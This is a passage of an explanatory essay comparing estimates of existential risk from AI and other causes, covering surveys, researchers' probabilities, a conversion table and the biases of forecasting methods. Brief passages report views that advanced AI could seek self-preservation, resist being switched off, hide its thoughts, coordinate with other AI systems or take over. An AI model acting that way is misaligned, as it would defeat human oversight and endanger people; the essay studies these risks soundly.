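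*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the results of surveying a Harvard audience before and after a talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The mean estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50.5% to 56.9% after about an hour of talk and questions. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

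Two features of the Harvard question probably raised the answers. Its premise was that nobody outside the companies would do much to restrain them, so someone who expects governments to step in could answer 50% and still put the overall risk far lower. It also had seven answer ranges, only one of which was below 5%.

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked language models from 33 developers the question that AI researchers had answered in 2023. The middle 90% of the models' answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. The models' agreement is little reason to trust the 10% figure, because developers train them on much of the same text, which probably includes reports of expert surveys. Of the models' explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk thinks the answers are unlikely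 to be independent judgements.

More expensive models gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for a model that costs $0.03 per million tokens (word fragments) of input to 13.2% for one that costs $16. Price is a rough guide to ability, but expensive models may also differ in how developers trained them.

Some other polls use the word "catastrophe" for much milder events. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports a poll by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland in which experts put the chance of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5% from dangerous AI capabilities and 12.8% from false information. False information is very unlikely to end humanity in five years, so these figures are not comparable with those in the table.

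*Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports the Institute for Security and Technology's survey of people who work in national security. For 61% of respondents, the risk had reached or passed the highest level they would accept to keep America ahead in AI. That level could be 1% for one person and 30% for another.

### What AI researchers said in late 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, supported him and put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10%. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* gives his time horizon as the next ten years.

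*Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger considered current risks low and that his 10% figure was for a future "without proper safeguards". If he meant that as a condition, his overall estimate would be lower.

Other reports combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline. The headline of Chen's (2026) *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* attributes the combined claim to Coxon, although the article quotes the two men separately. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) uses the same deadline. The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026) calls one employee's opinion "Anthropic's admission". If the risk were 10% over ten years and the same every year, it would be only about 4% by the end of 2030. Hubinger's figure for 2030 would presumably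 be even lower, since he thinks most of the danger comes from more advanced systems.

Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave a similar figure without the ten-year limit. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that he saw at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction and that he called this "ridiculously high".

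Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gives a much higher estimate. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. This estimate covers only extinction and has no deadline. According to a summary of his essay, *Media Monitor* (2026), he does not claim precision. He argues that an AI would need only four skills to kill everyone: hacking, persuading people, hiding its thoughts and coordinating with other AI systems. He thinks companies already train for abilities very close to these. If he is right, AI may soon be able to kill everyone, but the 50% also depends on the goals AI systems have and how people respond. Irving also says that the most basic debates about AI safety remain unresolved.

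Some researchers instead estimate the chance of an AI takeover, which would not necessarily kill everyone. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guesses that if AI took over, about half of the people then alive would die, and humans would have around a 25% chance of going extinct within 300 years. At that rate, a 40% chance of takeover would include a 10% chance of extinction.

### Famous figures and the sceptics

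Many AI researchers and executives call their estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe "p(doom)". Scribner points out that some mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. He lists about 20% for Elon Musk, 10–25% for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton. An earlier paper, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), gives about 50% for Hinton and the same for Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback. Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

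Estimates near 0% or 100% need especially careful reporting. Scribner gives 99.99% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whereas *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* gives 99%. Although the figures differ by less than one percentage point, the first leaves humanity one chance in 10,000 of avoiding existential catastrophe and the second leaves one in 100.

At the other extreme, *The Economics of p(doom)* credits Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs and a prominent sceptic, with "a confident 0%". Scribner quotes him as saying only that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, so someone who agreed with them and with LeCun might still put the risk from AI at several tenths of a percent.

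*The Economics of p(doom)* also splits the risk into four factors, but unlike Carlsmith, it starts with the totals that well-known people have given and chooses values for the factors that fit them. This helps show what someone with a given total might believe, but it doesn't independently support any of the totals.

In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) calls predictions that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible, but gives no numerical estimate of his own. He accepts that AI systems can now improve some of their own components, but sees no sign of a process that would keep accelerating without human direction. He compares this with attempts to create life in a laboratory, where chemists have made many of the parts but cannot get them to sustain one another.

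This is an objection to forecasts that depend on runaway self-improvement, and it may be a good reason to expect slower progress. It is weaker against Carlsmith's argument, which requires only systems that outperform people at tasks that bring power. Human engineers could build such systems one improvement at a time.

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects to giving numbers at all. He argues that when people hear "10%" from a company's head of alignment science, they take it for an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. The confusion over Hubinger's figure supports Gold's worry. Vaguer language would avoid false precision, but it would also make it harder to see that Hubinger and Irving disagree by up to a factor of five.

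Others who take the danger seriously say they are unsure how large it is. The mathematician Timothy Gowers agreed to advise a new institute for AI safety in 2026. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), he explains that he agreed because he did not know how worried to be, and that until recently climate change had worried him more.

### Why experts disagree

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* looks for the beliefs behind these differences. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and received 111 responses. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements about AI rather than giving probabilities, and their answers formed two clusters.

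People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. People in the other cluster saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

A difference like this can greatly change an estimate. Someone who sees AI as a tool might give Carlsmith's third premise 4% instead of 40%, which would lower the total from 5% to 0.5% even if they agreed with him about everything else.

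Field also found that many of the surveyed experts had never studied the arguments for concern. About 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Of those who knew about "scalable oversight", or ways to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

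Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with this research than from disagreement with it. The evidence for that is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that people overstate catastrophic risks was only 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. Scepticism may also cause unfamiliarity, since people who think a danger is imaginary have little reason to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey, and they were unusually worried and familiar with the terms.

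Field also gave respondents a short passage to read, which barely changed their answers. The Harvard audience changed their answers more, but they had listened to a persuasive speaker for an hour before answering the same questions again. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project is a stronger test of whether arguments change people's estimates, because its sceptics spent far longer on the arguments and still hardly changed theirs.

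## The estimates on one scale

Published estimates of the risk that humanity ends or loses its prospects range from 1% to 50%, but they cover different events and periods and rest on different assumptions. The table lists the main estimates, and its last column converts them to a risk per century, where that makes sense, by assuming a constant annual rate.

| Estimate | Event | Causes | Period | Condition | Whose answer | Figure | Risk per century |
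|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie, 1996 | Extinction | All | Five centuries | None | His own lower limit | 30% | 6.9% |
| Bostrom, 2002 | Existential catastrophe | All | No limit | None | His own lower limit | 25% | Not convertible |
| Rees, 2003 | End of present civilisation | All | To 2100 | None | His own lower limit | 50% | 51% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Extinction | All | To 2100 | None | Median of conference guests | 19% | 20% |
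| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | "Extremely bad" outcome | AI | No limit | High-level machine intelligence exists | Median of AI researchers | 5% | Not convertible |
| Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, 2019 | Extinction | Natural | Any year | None | Calculated upper limit | 1 in 87,000 a year | 0.1% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | All | 100 years | None | His own best guess | 1 in 6 | 17% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe | Power-seeking AI | To 2070 | None | His own product of six probabilities | 5% | Not convertible |
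| Tournament, 2022 | Extinction | All | To 2100 | None | Median of experts | 6% | 7.6% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Extinction | All | To 2100 | None | Median of superforecasters | 1% | 1.3% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | AI | 100 years | None | Median of AI researchers | 5% | 5% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | All | To 2100 | None | Median | 25% | 32% |
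| Expert panel, 2026 | Death of over 10% of humanity | All | To 2100 | Rapid AI progress | Median of experts | 15% | Not convertible |

### What the conversion changes

Converting an estimate of risk by 2100 to a full hundred years usually changes it little. The 2008 survey's 19% covered 92 years, and it becomes 20% over a century if the yearly risk is constant. If the risk is concentrated in the next few decades, the century figure is closer to 19%, but it can't be lower, because the century includes the original 92 years.

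Leslie's conversion is much less reliable. A 30% risk over five centuries is compatible with anything from almost 0% to 30% in the first century, and the 6.9% figure assumes that the risk is the same in each. The conversion still prevents a misleading comparison between Leslie's 30% and the survey's 19%. At a constant rate, Leslie's estimate is only about a third of the survey's.

Bostrom's 25% and the AI researchers' 5% from 2016 have no end date, so they can't be converted to a rate. The expert panel's 15% applies only if progress is rapid. Carlsmith's 5% is unconditional and covers the period to 2070, but it estimates the danger from the arrival of a new kind of system. If that system arrives before 2070 without catastrophe, much of the danger may be over, so there is no reason to expect another 5% risk by 2120.

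Estimates with the same number can also be different claims. Three of the table's estimates for AI are 5%, as is the 2008 survey's median for AI. Someone could accept one of these four estimates and reject the other three without contradiction.

Four rows give unconditional estimates for the same event, human extinction from all causes. Their figures for a century are 1.3%, 6.9%, 7.6% and 20%. The highest is 16 times the lowest, and differences in definition or time horizon can't explain much of that gap. The world changed between 1996 and 2022, but that can't explain the difference between two of the three lowest figures, which different groups gave in the same tournament.

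### Rees's civilisation and the survey's extinction

Rees's 50% is for a collapse of civilization, while the 2008 survey's 19% is for human extinction. The two would be consistent if 38% of collapses killed everyone, but Rees thought a collapse was much less likely than that to do so. If one collapse in 20 did, his extinction risk would be 2.5%, about an eighth of the survey's. The difference in definitions can therefore more than account for the gap, and the conference guests surveyed were probably more worried about extinction than Rees was.

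Sandberg and Bostrom also asked about disasters that kill at least a billion people, which are closer to what Rees had in mind. Suppose the dangers are independent, and leave out nuclear war because the figure for all wars already includes it. The medians then combine to

1 − (0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.99) = 49.8%

That total is almost exactly Rees's figure, though the match is partly luck. Medians from different people don't combine neatly, and if engineered pandemics and nanotechnology weapons would kill a billion people only in a war, the total drops to 38%. Civilisation might also survive a billion deaths, about 15% of the population in 2008. But Rees and the conference guests seem to have expected a similar amount of disaster and to have disagreed about whether anyone would survive it.

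### Ord's existential catastrophe and the tournament's extinction

Ord's 1 in 6 over a hundred years is equivalent to about 13% over the tournament's 78 years. That is about twice the experts' 6% for extinction and 13 times the superforecasters' 1%. Ord also counted permanent collapse and permanent dystopia, which the tournament left out.

Experts in the tournament gave a 20% chance that a disaster would kill more than a tenth of humanity, including the 6% for extinction. If civilisation never recovered from about half of the disasters in the remaining 14 percentage points, the experts' estimate of existential risk would match Ord's. The superforecasters' total was 9%, so their estimate would be below his even if civilisation recovered from none of these disasters. It could reach his only if it also included dystopias or AI takeovers that killed relatively few people.

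Half is a very high share of disasters short of extinction to treat as permanent if, as Bostrom thinks, civilisation would probably recover even from a complete collapse. If one in ten were permanent, the experts' figure would rise to 7.4% and the superforecasters' to 1.8%. Ord's estimate would still be nearly twice the experts' and seven times the superforecasters'. On that assumption, most of the gap between Ord and the superforecasters is real disagreement.

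Ord and the superforecasters certainly disagree about engineered pandemics, even allowing for their different definitions. Superforecasters gave only a 0.8% chance that such a pandemic would kill a tenth of humanity. A disease that permanently ended civilisation would almost surely kill at least that many, so its probability should be no higher than about 0.8% on their estimate. Ord's 1 in 30 comes to 2.6% over the same period, which is at least three times as high.

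The reverse is true of nuclear war. Aird quotes an interview in which Ord split his 1 in 1,000 estimate into a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war and a 2% chance that such a war would end humanity's potential. The superforecasters' medians imply a 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe and a 1.9% chance that it would cause extinction. These figures are close to Ord's, but the end of humanity's potential includes more than extinction. The superforecasters might have given a higher estimate than Ord if they had been asked his question.

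People who agree on a definition can still give very different estimates. Aird lists two versions of a model by David Denkenberger, who works on feeding people after global disasters. The model estimates how much each year's risk of a disaster reduces humanity's long-term potential. For a 10% shortfall in the world's food production, Denkenberger estimated 0.15%. Sandberg adapted the model to measure the same thing and got 0.00023%, about 650 times less.

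The wording in the literature makes such comparisons harder. The review *Extinction of the human species* uses "existential risk" and "extinction risk" interchangeably, which is convenient in a paper about extinction but encourages the common misreading of Ord's 1 in 6 as an estimate of extinction risk alone.

### Natural and technological risk side by side

Few sources give figures for both natural and technological risk. Leslie, Rees, the Stern Review and Bostrom's 2002 paper gave only totals, the AI surveys and Carlsmith covered only AI, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues covered only nature. The 2008 survey gave no total for natural risk, and its ratio of 40 to 1 compares only engineered with natural pandemics.

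Besides Ord and the tournament, the main source with estimates for both natural and technological risks is Pamlin and Armstrong's 2015 report for the Global Challenges Foundation. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, quote its estimates for extinction or a collapse without recovery. The estimates for natural risks are 0.0001% for pandemics, 0.00013% for asteroids and 0.00003% for supervolcanoes. The estimate is 0.005% for nuclear war and 0.01% each for climate change, synthetic biology and nanotechnology. For AI, the report gives a range of 0–10%.

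The next table counts natural pandemics as a natural risk for every source. The last column replaces each source's estimate of natural risk with the upper limit from the survival record, 1 in 870 per century. For the tournament, which covers a shorter period, this limit is scaled down to match.

| Source | Technological | Natural | Ratio | Ratio with natural risk at its upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
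| Pamlin and Armstrong, AI at 0% | 0.035% | 0.00026% | 135 to 1 | 0.3 to 1 |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, AI at 10% | 10% | 0.00026% | 39,000 to 1 | 87 to 1 |
| Ord | 17% | 0.02% | 830 to 1 | 145 to 1 |
| Tournament experts | 4.55% | about 0.015% | 300 to 1 | 51 to 1 |
| Tournament superforecasters | 0.46% | 0.006% | 76 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

In every estimate, the risk from technology is higher than the risk from nature, but the ratio between them varies by a factor of about 500. Humanity's survival record helps explain both the agreement and the variation. It rules out a high natural risk, so anyone who puts the risk from technology above about 0.1% a century has to rank it higher. Even the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project put the risk from AI alone at 0.12%. People can therefore agree on the order while disagreeing widely about how large the risk from technology is.

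The ratio of technological to natural risk is uncertain because neither figure is reliable. The survival record limits how high natural risk could be but not how low, so the natural figures in the table all fit the record even though they differ by a factor of 77. Natural risk is the ratio's denominator and is tiny, so small changes to it change the ratio greatly. Nothing comparable limits the technological figures, which differ by a factor of nearly 500.

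The last column is a harsher test, since it gives nature the highest risk that the record comfortably allows. The order holds except when Pamlin and Armstrong's AI risk is zero. (The upper limit is for extinction, so it is an imperfect stand-in for Ord's and for Pamlin and Armstrong's wider event.)

The ratio also depends on how bad the disaster has to be. Pamlin and Armstrong gave a second set of estimates, for disasters large enough to start a chain of events that could end in permanent collapse or extinction. They gave pandemics alone a 5% chance and all natural dangers together only slightly more. The same four technologies total about 12%, or 22% with AI at its maximum. The ratio is then between 2 and 4 to 1, compared with at least 135 to 1 for permanent collapse or extinction itself. The tournament's ratios also fell, to 7 and 24 to 1, for disasters that kill a tenth of humanity.

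### Shared authors and borrowed numbers

Most of the people who made these estimates did not work separately, so their agreement that technology poses the greater risk is weaker evidence than agreement among independent estimates would be. Bostrom gave his own estimate in 2002, helped run the 2008 survey and the 2012–13 poll of AI researchers, and directed the institute where Ord and Sandberg worked. Ord co-wrote the calculation based on the survival record. Grace adapted her main question about AI from Bostrom's poll. Open Philanthropy helped pay for her later surveys, employed Carlsmith, and funded the 2023 project on disagreement about AI.

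Some estimates also draw on earlier ones. Rowe and Beard list the 2008 survey among the sources for the figures on AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology in Pamlin and Armstrong's 2015 report, and as the only source for its figure on unknown dangers. The midpoint of the report's 0–10% range for AI is 5%, the same as the survey's median, though that may be a coincidence. Pamlin and Armstrong also held one of their two expert workshops at Bostrom's institute. A 2017 paper by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie used the survey's pandemic medians as one of its three approaches to biological risk. The 2015 report and the 2017 paper are therefore only partly independent of the survey.

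A standard formula shows how much this can matter. If *n* estimates have errors with an average correlation of *r*, averaging them is only as informative as averaging this many independent ones:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Eight published estimates with a correlation of 0.5 would carry about as much information as 1.8 independent ones. Nobody has measured the correlation between these estimates, so 0.5 is only an illustration.

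Some of the evidence for ranking technology above nature comes from outside this circle. Fossils and extinction rates for other mammals don't depend on anyone's opinion of technology. The superforecasters are more independent than most, since few of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, and they still put technology first. But their ratio of technological to natural risk is the lowest in the table, so the shared background of the other sources may have inflated the gap.

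### Are the famous estimates typical?

Aird's database offers a check, because he tried to collect every estimate he could find. The May 2020 version has eight estimates of total risk that he could convert to risk over a century. Their median is 17.6% and their mean is 18.2%, both close to Ord's 17%.

That closeness depends partly on two of the eight estimates that may not be about existential risk. One is Rees's figure for civilisation. The other comes from a 2016 paper by Fergus Simpson that revives the doomsday argument. Beard and colleagues describe its result as a 20% chance that humanity will not survive the century, but the sentence Aird quotes is about "global catastrophic risk". Without these two estimates, the median falls to 11.9%.

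The four best-known of the eight estimates, from Leslie, Rees, the 2008 survey and Ord, have a median of 18.7%. The other four have a median of 9.7%. They are MacAskill's 1%, a 2019 Metaculus median of 1%, Simpson's 18% and a figure of about 30% from a 2009 book by Willard Wells, who also started from the doomsday argument. Higher estimates may be more likely to become well known, but eight estimates are too few to tell.

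The famous figures for AI look typical of Aird's nine main entries. These run from Fodor's 0.05% to 50% from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, with a median of 5% or 10%, depending on how one reads Pamlin and Armstrong's range. For natural hazards other than pandemics, there is little to compare because Aird's only sources are Ord, Pamlin and Armstrong, and the survival calculation that Ord co-wrote.

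Aird's database contains some mistakes, which matter because others build on it. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, for example, draws heavily on it. Rowe and Beard explain that Millett and Snyder-Beattie multiplied a chance of up to 0.8% a year that research would start a pandemic by a 1 in 10,000 chance that the pandemic would be existential, which gives at most 8 in 10 million a year. Aird lists 8 in 100,000, a hundred times higher, and guesses that the pandemic is natural. He also gives Pamlin and Armstrong's figure for synthetic biology as 0.0001%, whereas Rowe and Beard quote 0.01%. He does mark both works as ones he had not properly read. He also warns that the estimates "are unlikely to be very independent", and the May 2023 version keeps that warning.

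The review by Beard and colleagues is broader, with 67 claims about 13 kinds of hazard, and it includes nearly all the best-known estimates made before 2020. But the 2008 survey appears five times in its numbered list, once for each of four dangers and once for the total. Many other entries give only the chance of the triggering event. For example, most of the nuclear figures in Rowe and Beard's earlier version are for the chance of a war, with no estimate of how many people would survive it.

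Rowe and Beard's starting sample was not neutral either. They began with three existing catalogues, one of which was Pamlin and Armstrong's own bibliography, and Aird later drew on the finished review. These collections are much better evidence of which estimates circulate among people who study existential risk than of what other scientists think.

One attempt to interview other scientists suggests why their views are missing. Beard and colleagues report that David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural outbreak that kills a billion people. At first they disputed that this could happen. When he asked what properties such a disease would need, all but one came to accept that it was possible, and their answers agreed reasonably well. They still refused to let him quote them, because they thought merely discussing such an extreme event could damage their reputations.

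## How far the numbers can be trusted

Most estimates of existential risk come from asking people for a number, and how the question is asked can change the answer far more than any disagreement between experts does.

### Percentages and odds

Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for percentages, they gave median estimates of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, respondents from the same sample first read ten examples of known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They then completed the phrase "a 1-in-X chance". Their median estimates were 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which are 750,000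 and 600,000 times lower than the percentage estimates.

The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which mattered. People may have treated the examples of lightning strikes and presidents as a hint about the kind of number to give. A reader of the institute's announcement proposed testing the two separately by showing some people the rare examples as percentages and showing others odds only for common events, such as rolling a five.

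The lower answer isn't clearly the more careful one either. The median superforecaster in the tournament gave a 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100. Anyone who accepts that figure and also puts the chance of extinction from all causes at 1 in 15 million must think that at most one nuclear catastrophe in 600,000 would kill everyone. Hardly anybody knows enough about nuclear winter to be that sure. Some respondents may simply have picked a number that seemed small on the scale they were given, such as 5% on a scale of 0 to 100 or one in many millions on a scale with examples involving presidents.

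Katja Grace, who asks AI researchers for percentages in her surveys, answers this worry in AI Impacts' FAQ. She knows of only one study that has found the effect, and calls it extreme and surprising. She writes that even if the effect were common, that would not show that the lower answers are more reliable. She also doubts that her respondents write 5% when they mean a tiny probability. A person who believes 0.0001% and wants a whole number would enter 0 or 1, and many respondents gave 10% or more. Researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than those from researchers who had not.

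These are good reasons to think that her respondents meant what they wrote, but weaker evidence that they had a stable belief before the survey. A member of the institute's staff, speaking personally, expected the effect to be smaller among experts, most of whom already had views, and among superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. Even a much smaller effect would matter. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' answers by a thousandth of the factor seen among the public, their 1% would become about 1 in 75,000. Their estimate for natural risk would presumably fall too, so the ratio between technological and natural risk might change less than either figure.

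The institute has since planned research on better ways to ask about rare events. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about those plans, notes that people usually treat a tiny probability as zero but give it too much weight when asked to think about it. Surveys may therefore raise people's estimates of rare risks simply by asking about them.

### Vivid causes and long lists

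People also judge how common a danger is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues gave 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters 106 pairs of causes of death, and asked which cause in each pair was more likely and by how many times. Strokes killed 85% more Americans than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose strokes. On average, the students thought accidents killed 25 times as many people as strokes, an error by a factor of 46. They also thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, though asthma killed about 20 times as many, and that accidents killed about as many as disease, though disease killed 15 times as many.

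Participants generally overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones, even though newspapers report deaths from these causes and governments count them. Instructions to avoid these errors did not help.

People tend to judge an event as more likely when it comes to mind easily, and this availability bias could push estimates of extinction risk either way. Films and news stories make an AI takeover or an asteroid impact easy to picture, which could raise estimates. But nobody remembers a human extinction, and unforeseen dangers don't come to mind at all, which could lower them.

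Describing a danger in detail can also make it seem more likely. According to *Support Theory* (1994), people judge an event more probable when its description lists the possibilities it includes, which psychologists call unpacking. For example, "death from heart disease, cancer or any other disease" tends to seem more likely than "death from disease". Listing the alternatives to an event lowers its judged probability. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues tested physicians on brief clinical cases and found that they too gave less weight to possibilities that were not listed.

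An earlier series of experiments, *Fault trees*, used a chart of reasons why a car might not start. The full chart had seven main branches, including the ignition, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and divided them among the branches. Some saw a version with three major branches missing. They should have moved all the cars from those branches to "all other problems", but they were "quite insensitive to what had been left out". Splitting one branch into two also made that problem seem more important.

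A survey that asks only about extinction from all causes will tend to get lower answers than one that first lists the causes. In Grace's surveys, naming loss of control as the cause doubled the median estimate for AI. It is unclear which kind of answer is better, since people may forget real dangers without a list but overestimate each danger when they see one. If *Support Theory* is right, a survey that first listed ways for humanity to survive would get lower answers than either kind of survey.

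The lists that experts have used also include more human-made risks than natural ones. Ord's table has three rows for natural risk and eight for anthropogenic risk, and seven of the eight dangers in the 2008 survey were human-made. This unpacking may have raised the technological totals. It is unlikely to explain much of the gap, because adding detail to the car chart had only small effects, while even the superforecasters put technological risk at 76 times natural risk.

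### Why nobody can win by predicting extinction

Forecasters normally improve by finding out how they did, and a good scoring rule also gives them a reason to be honest. The Brier score, for instance, is a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose someone believes that extinction has a 10% chance and enters the forecast *q*. If they would receive a score either way, their expected penalty would be

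0.9 × *q*² + 0.1 × (1 − *q*)²

The expected penalty is lowest when *q* is 10%, so a forecaster who believes the risk is 10% does best by reporting 10%. But if humanity dies out, nobody is left to receive the penalty, so the second term drops out. The remaining term, 0.9 × *q*², is lowest when *q* is zero.

Beard and colleagues note that Metaculus asks people to answer its extinction question "in good faith" because forecasters won't get a score if everyone is dead. *Is it so much to ask*, a forum post on the search for a reliable estimate of total existential risk, reports that some forecasters have joked, or so its author hopes, about betting low for this reason.

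Beard and colleagues discuss two ways around the problem: creating a market in something that would help people survive a catastrophe, such as places in shelters, and forecasting near misses, such as a terrorist group setting off a nuclear weapon. Both would produce forecasts that somebody could score, but of events other than existential catastrophes. The price of a shelter place, for example, would not reflect the risk of a disaster that also kills the people in shelters, because the place would then be worth nothing.

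Forecasters are usually judged instead by their record on ordinary questions. Good calibration (for example, rain on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance) shows that a person can turn evidence into sensible probabilities when evidence is available and the questions are familiar, but not that the skill extends to the year 2100. Beard and colleagues report that the superforecasters' accuracy fell markedly on questions more than a year ahead. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), who helped develop superforecasting, write that they designed it to help intelligence analysts, which required questions with quick answers, and never intended it to measure the risk of extreme events.

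Even a long track record may be weak evidence of how well someone estimates tiny probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the two forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred, and then by at most one percentage point. The better forecaster would need about a hundred million questions to have a 95% chance of coming out ahead on the logarithmic score, and about a trillion on the Brier score, both common scoring rules.

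Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a track record could not reveal a habit of overestimating extreme risks. That is true of the usual mix of questions, but a test made up entirely of rare events would reveal the habit much more quickly. Suppose a forecaster gave 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none happened. If the forecasts were right, there was only a 5% chance of that result. Telling 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million this way would take about 30,000 questions. That would be laborious but possible, and it would still leave open whether skill with rare events in general carries over to extinction.

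The logarithmic score also treats errors unequally. Someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, which no later success can offset. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an unsure forecaster will therefore lean towards the high end of their range. For extinction itself, though, nobody would be left to apply the penalty, which pushes forecasts lower. Which effect is stronger may depend on whether forecasters think about their scores at all.

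### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Some very low estimates come from calculations instead of opinions. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the chance of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the total risk is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

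The first term is the calculated risk multiplied by the chance that the argument holds, and the second is the risk if the argument is flawed multiplied by the chance of a flaw. When the calculated risk is one in a billion, the second term can easily be larger. In Bostrom's example, a one in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake raised the total to about one in a million.

Ord and colleagues then apply the reasoning to their own paper. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 90% chance that their method is mistaken and that one should accept the report's figure as it stands. That reader's estimate should be

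0.9 × (1 in a billion) + 0.1 × (1 in a million) ≈ 1 in 10 million

So even someone who is nearly convinced that the method is wrong should multiply the report's figure by about a hundred.

One in 1,000 is a modest assumption for how often serious flaws occur. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 and 10 papers in every 1,000 would be retracted if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The error may be in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial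 units and another expected metric ones.

One of their examples directly concerns extinction. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened near New York, physicists calculated that the chance of its producing a dangerous strangelet, the particle Rees also worried about, was below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. The argument did have a gap, because it treated the Earth's survival of natural particle collisions as evidence of safety without considering that nobody would be here to observe the outcome if the Earth had been destroyed. Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years.

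Their corrected figure was even lower, below one in a trillion. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the formula needs an estimate of the risk if the argument fails. This is its weak point, because that estimate is usually a guess. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it should be for particle colliders. The formula therefore gives a good reason to distrust an estimate of one in a billion, but it rarely supplies a better one.

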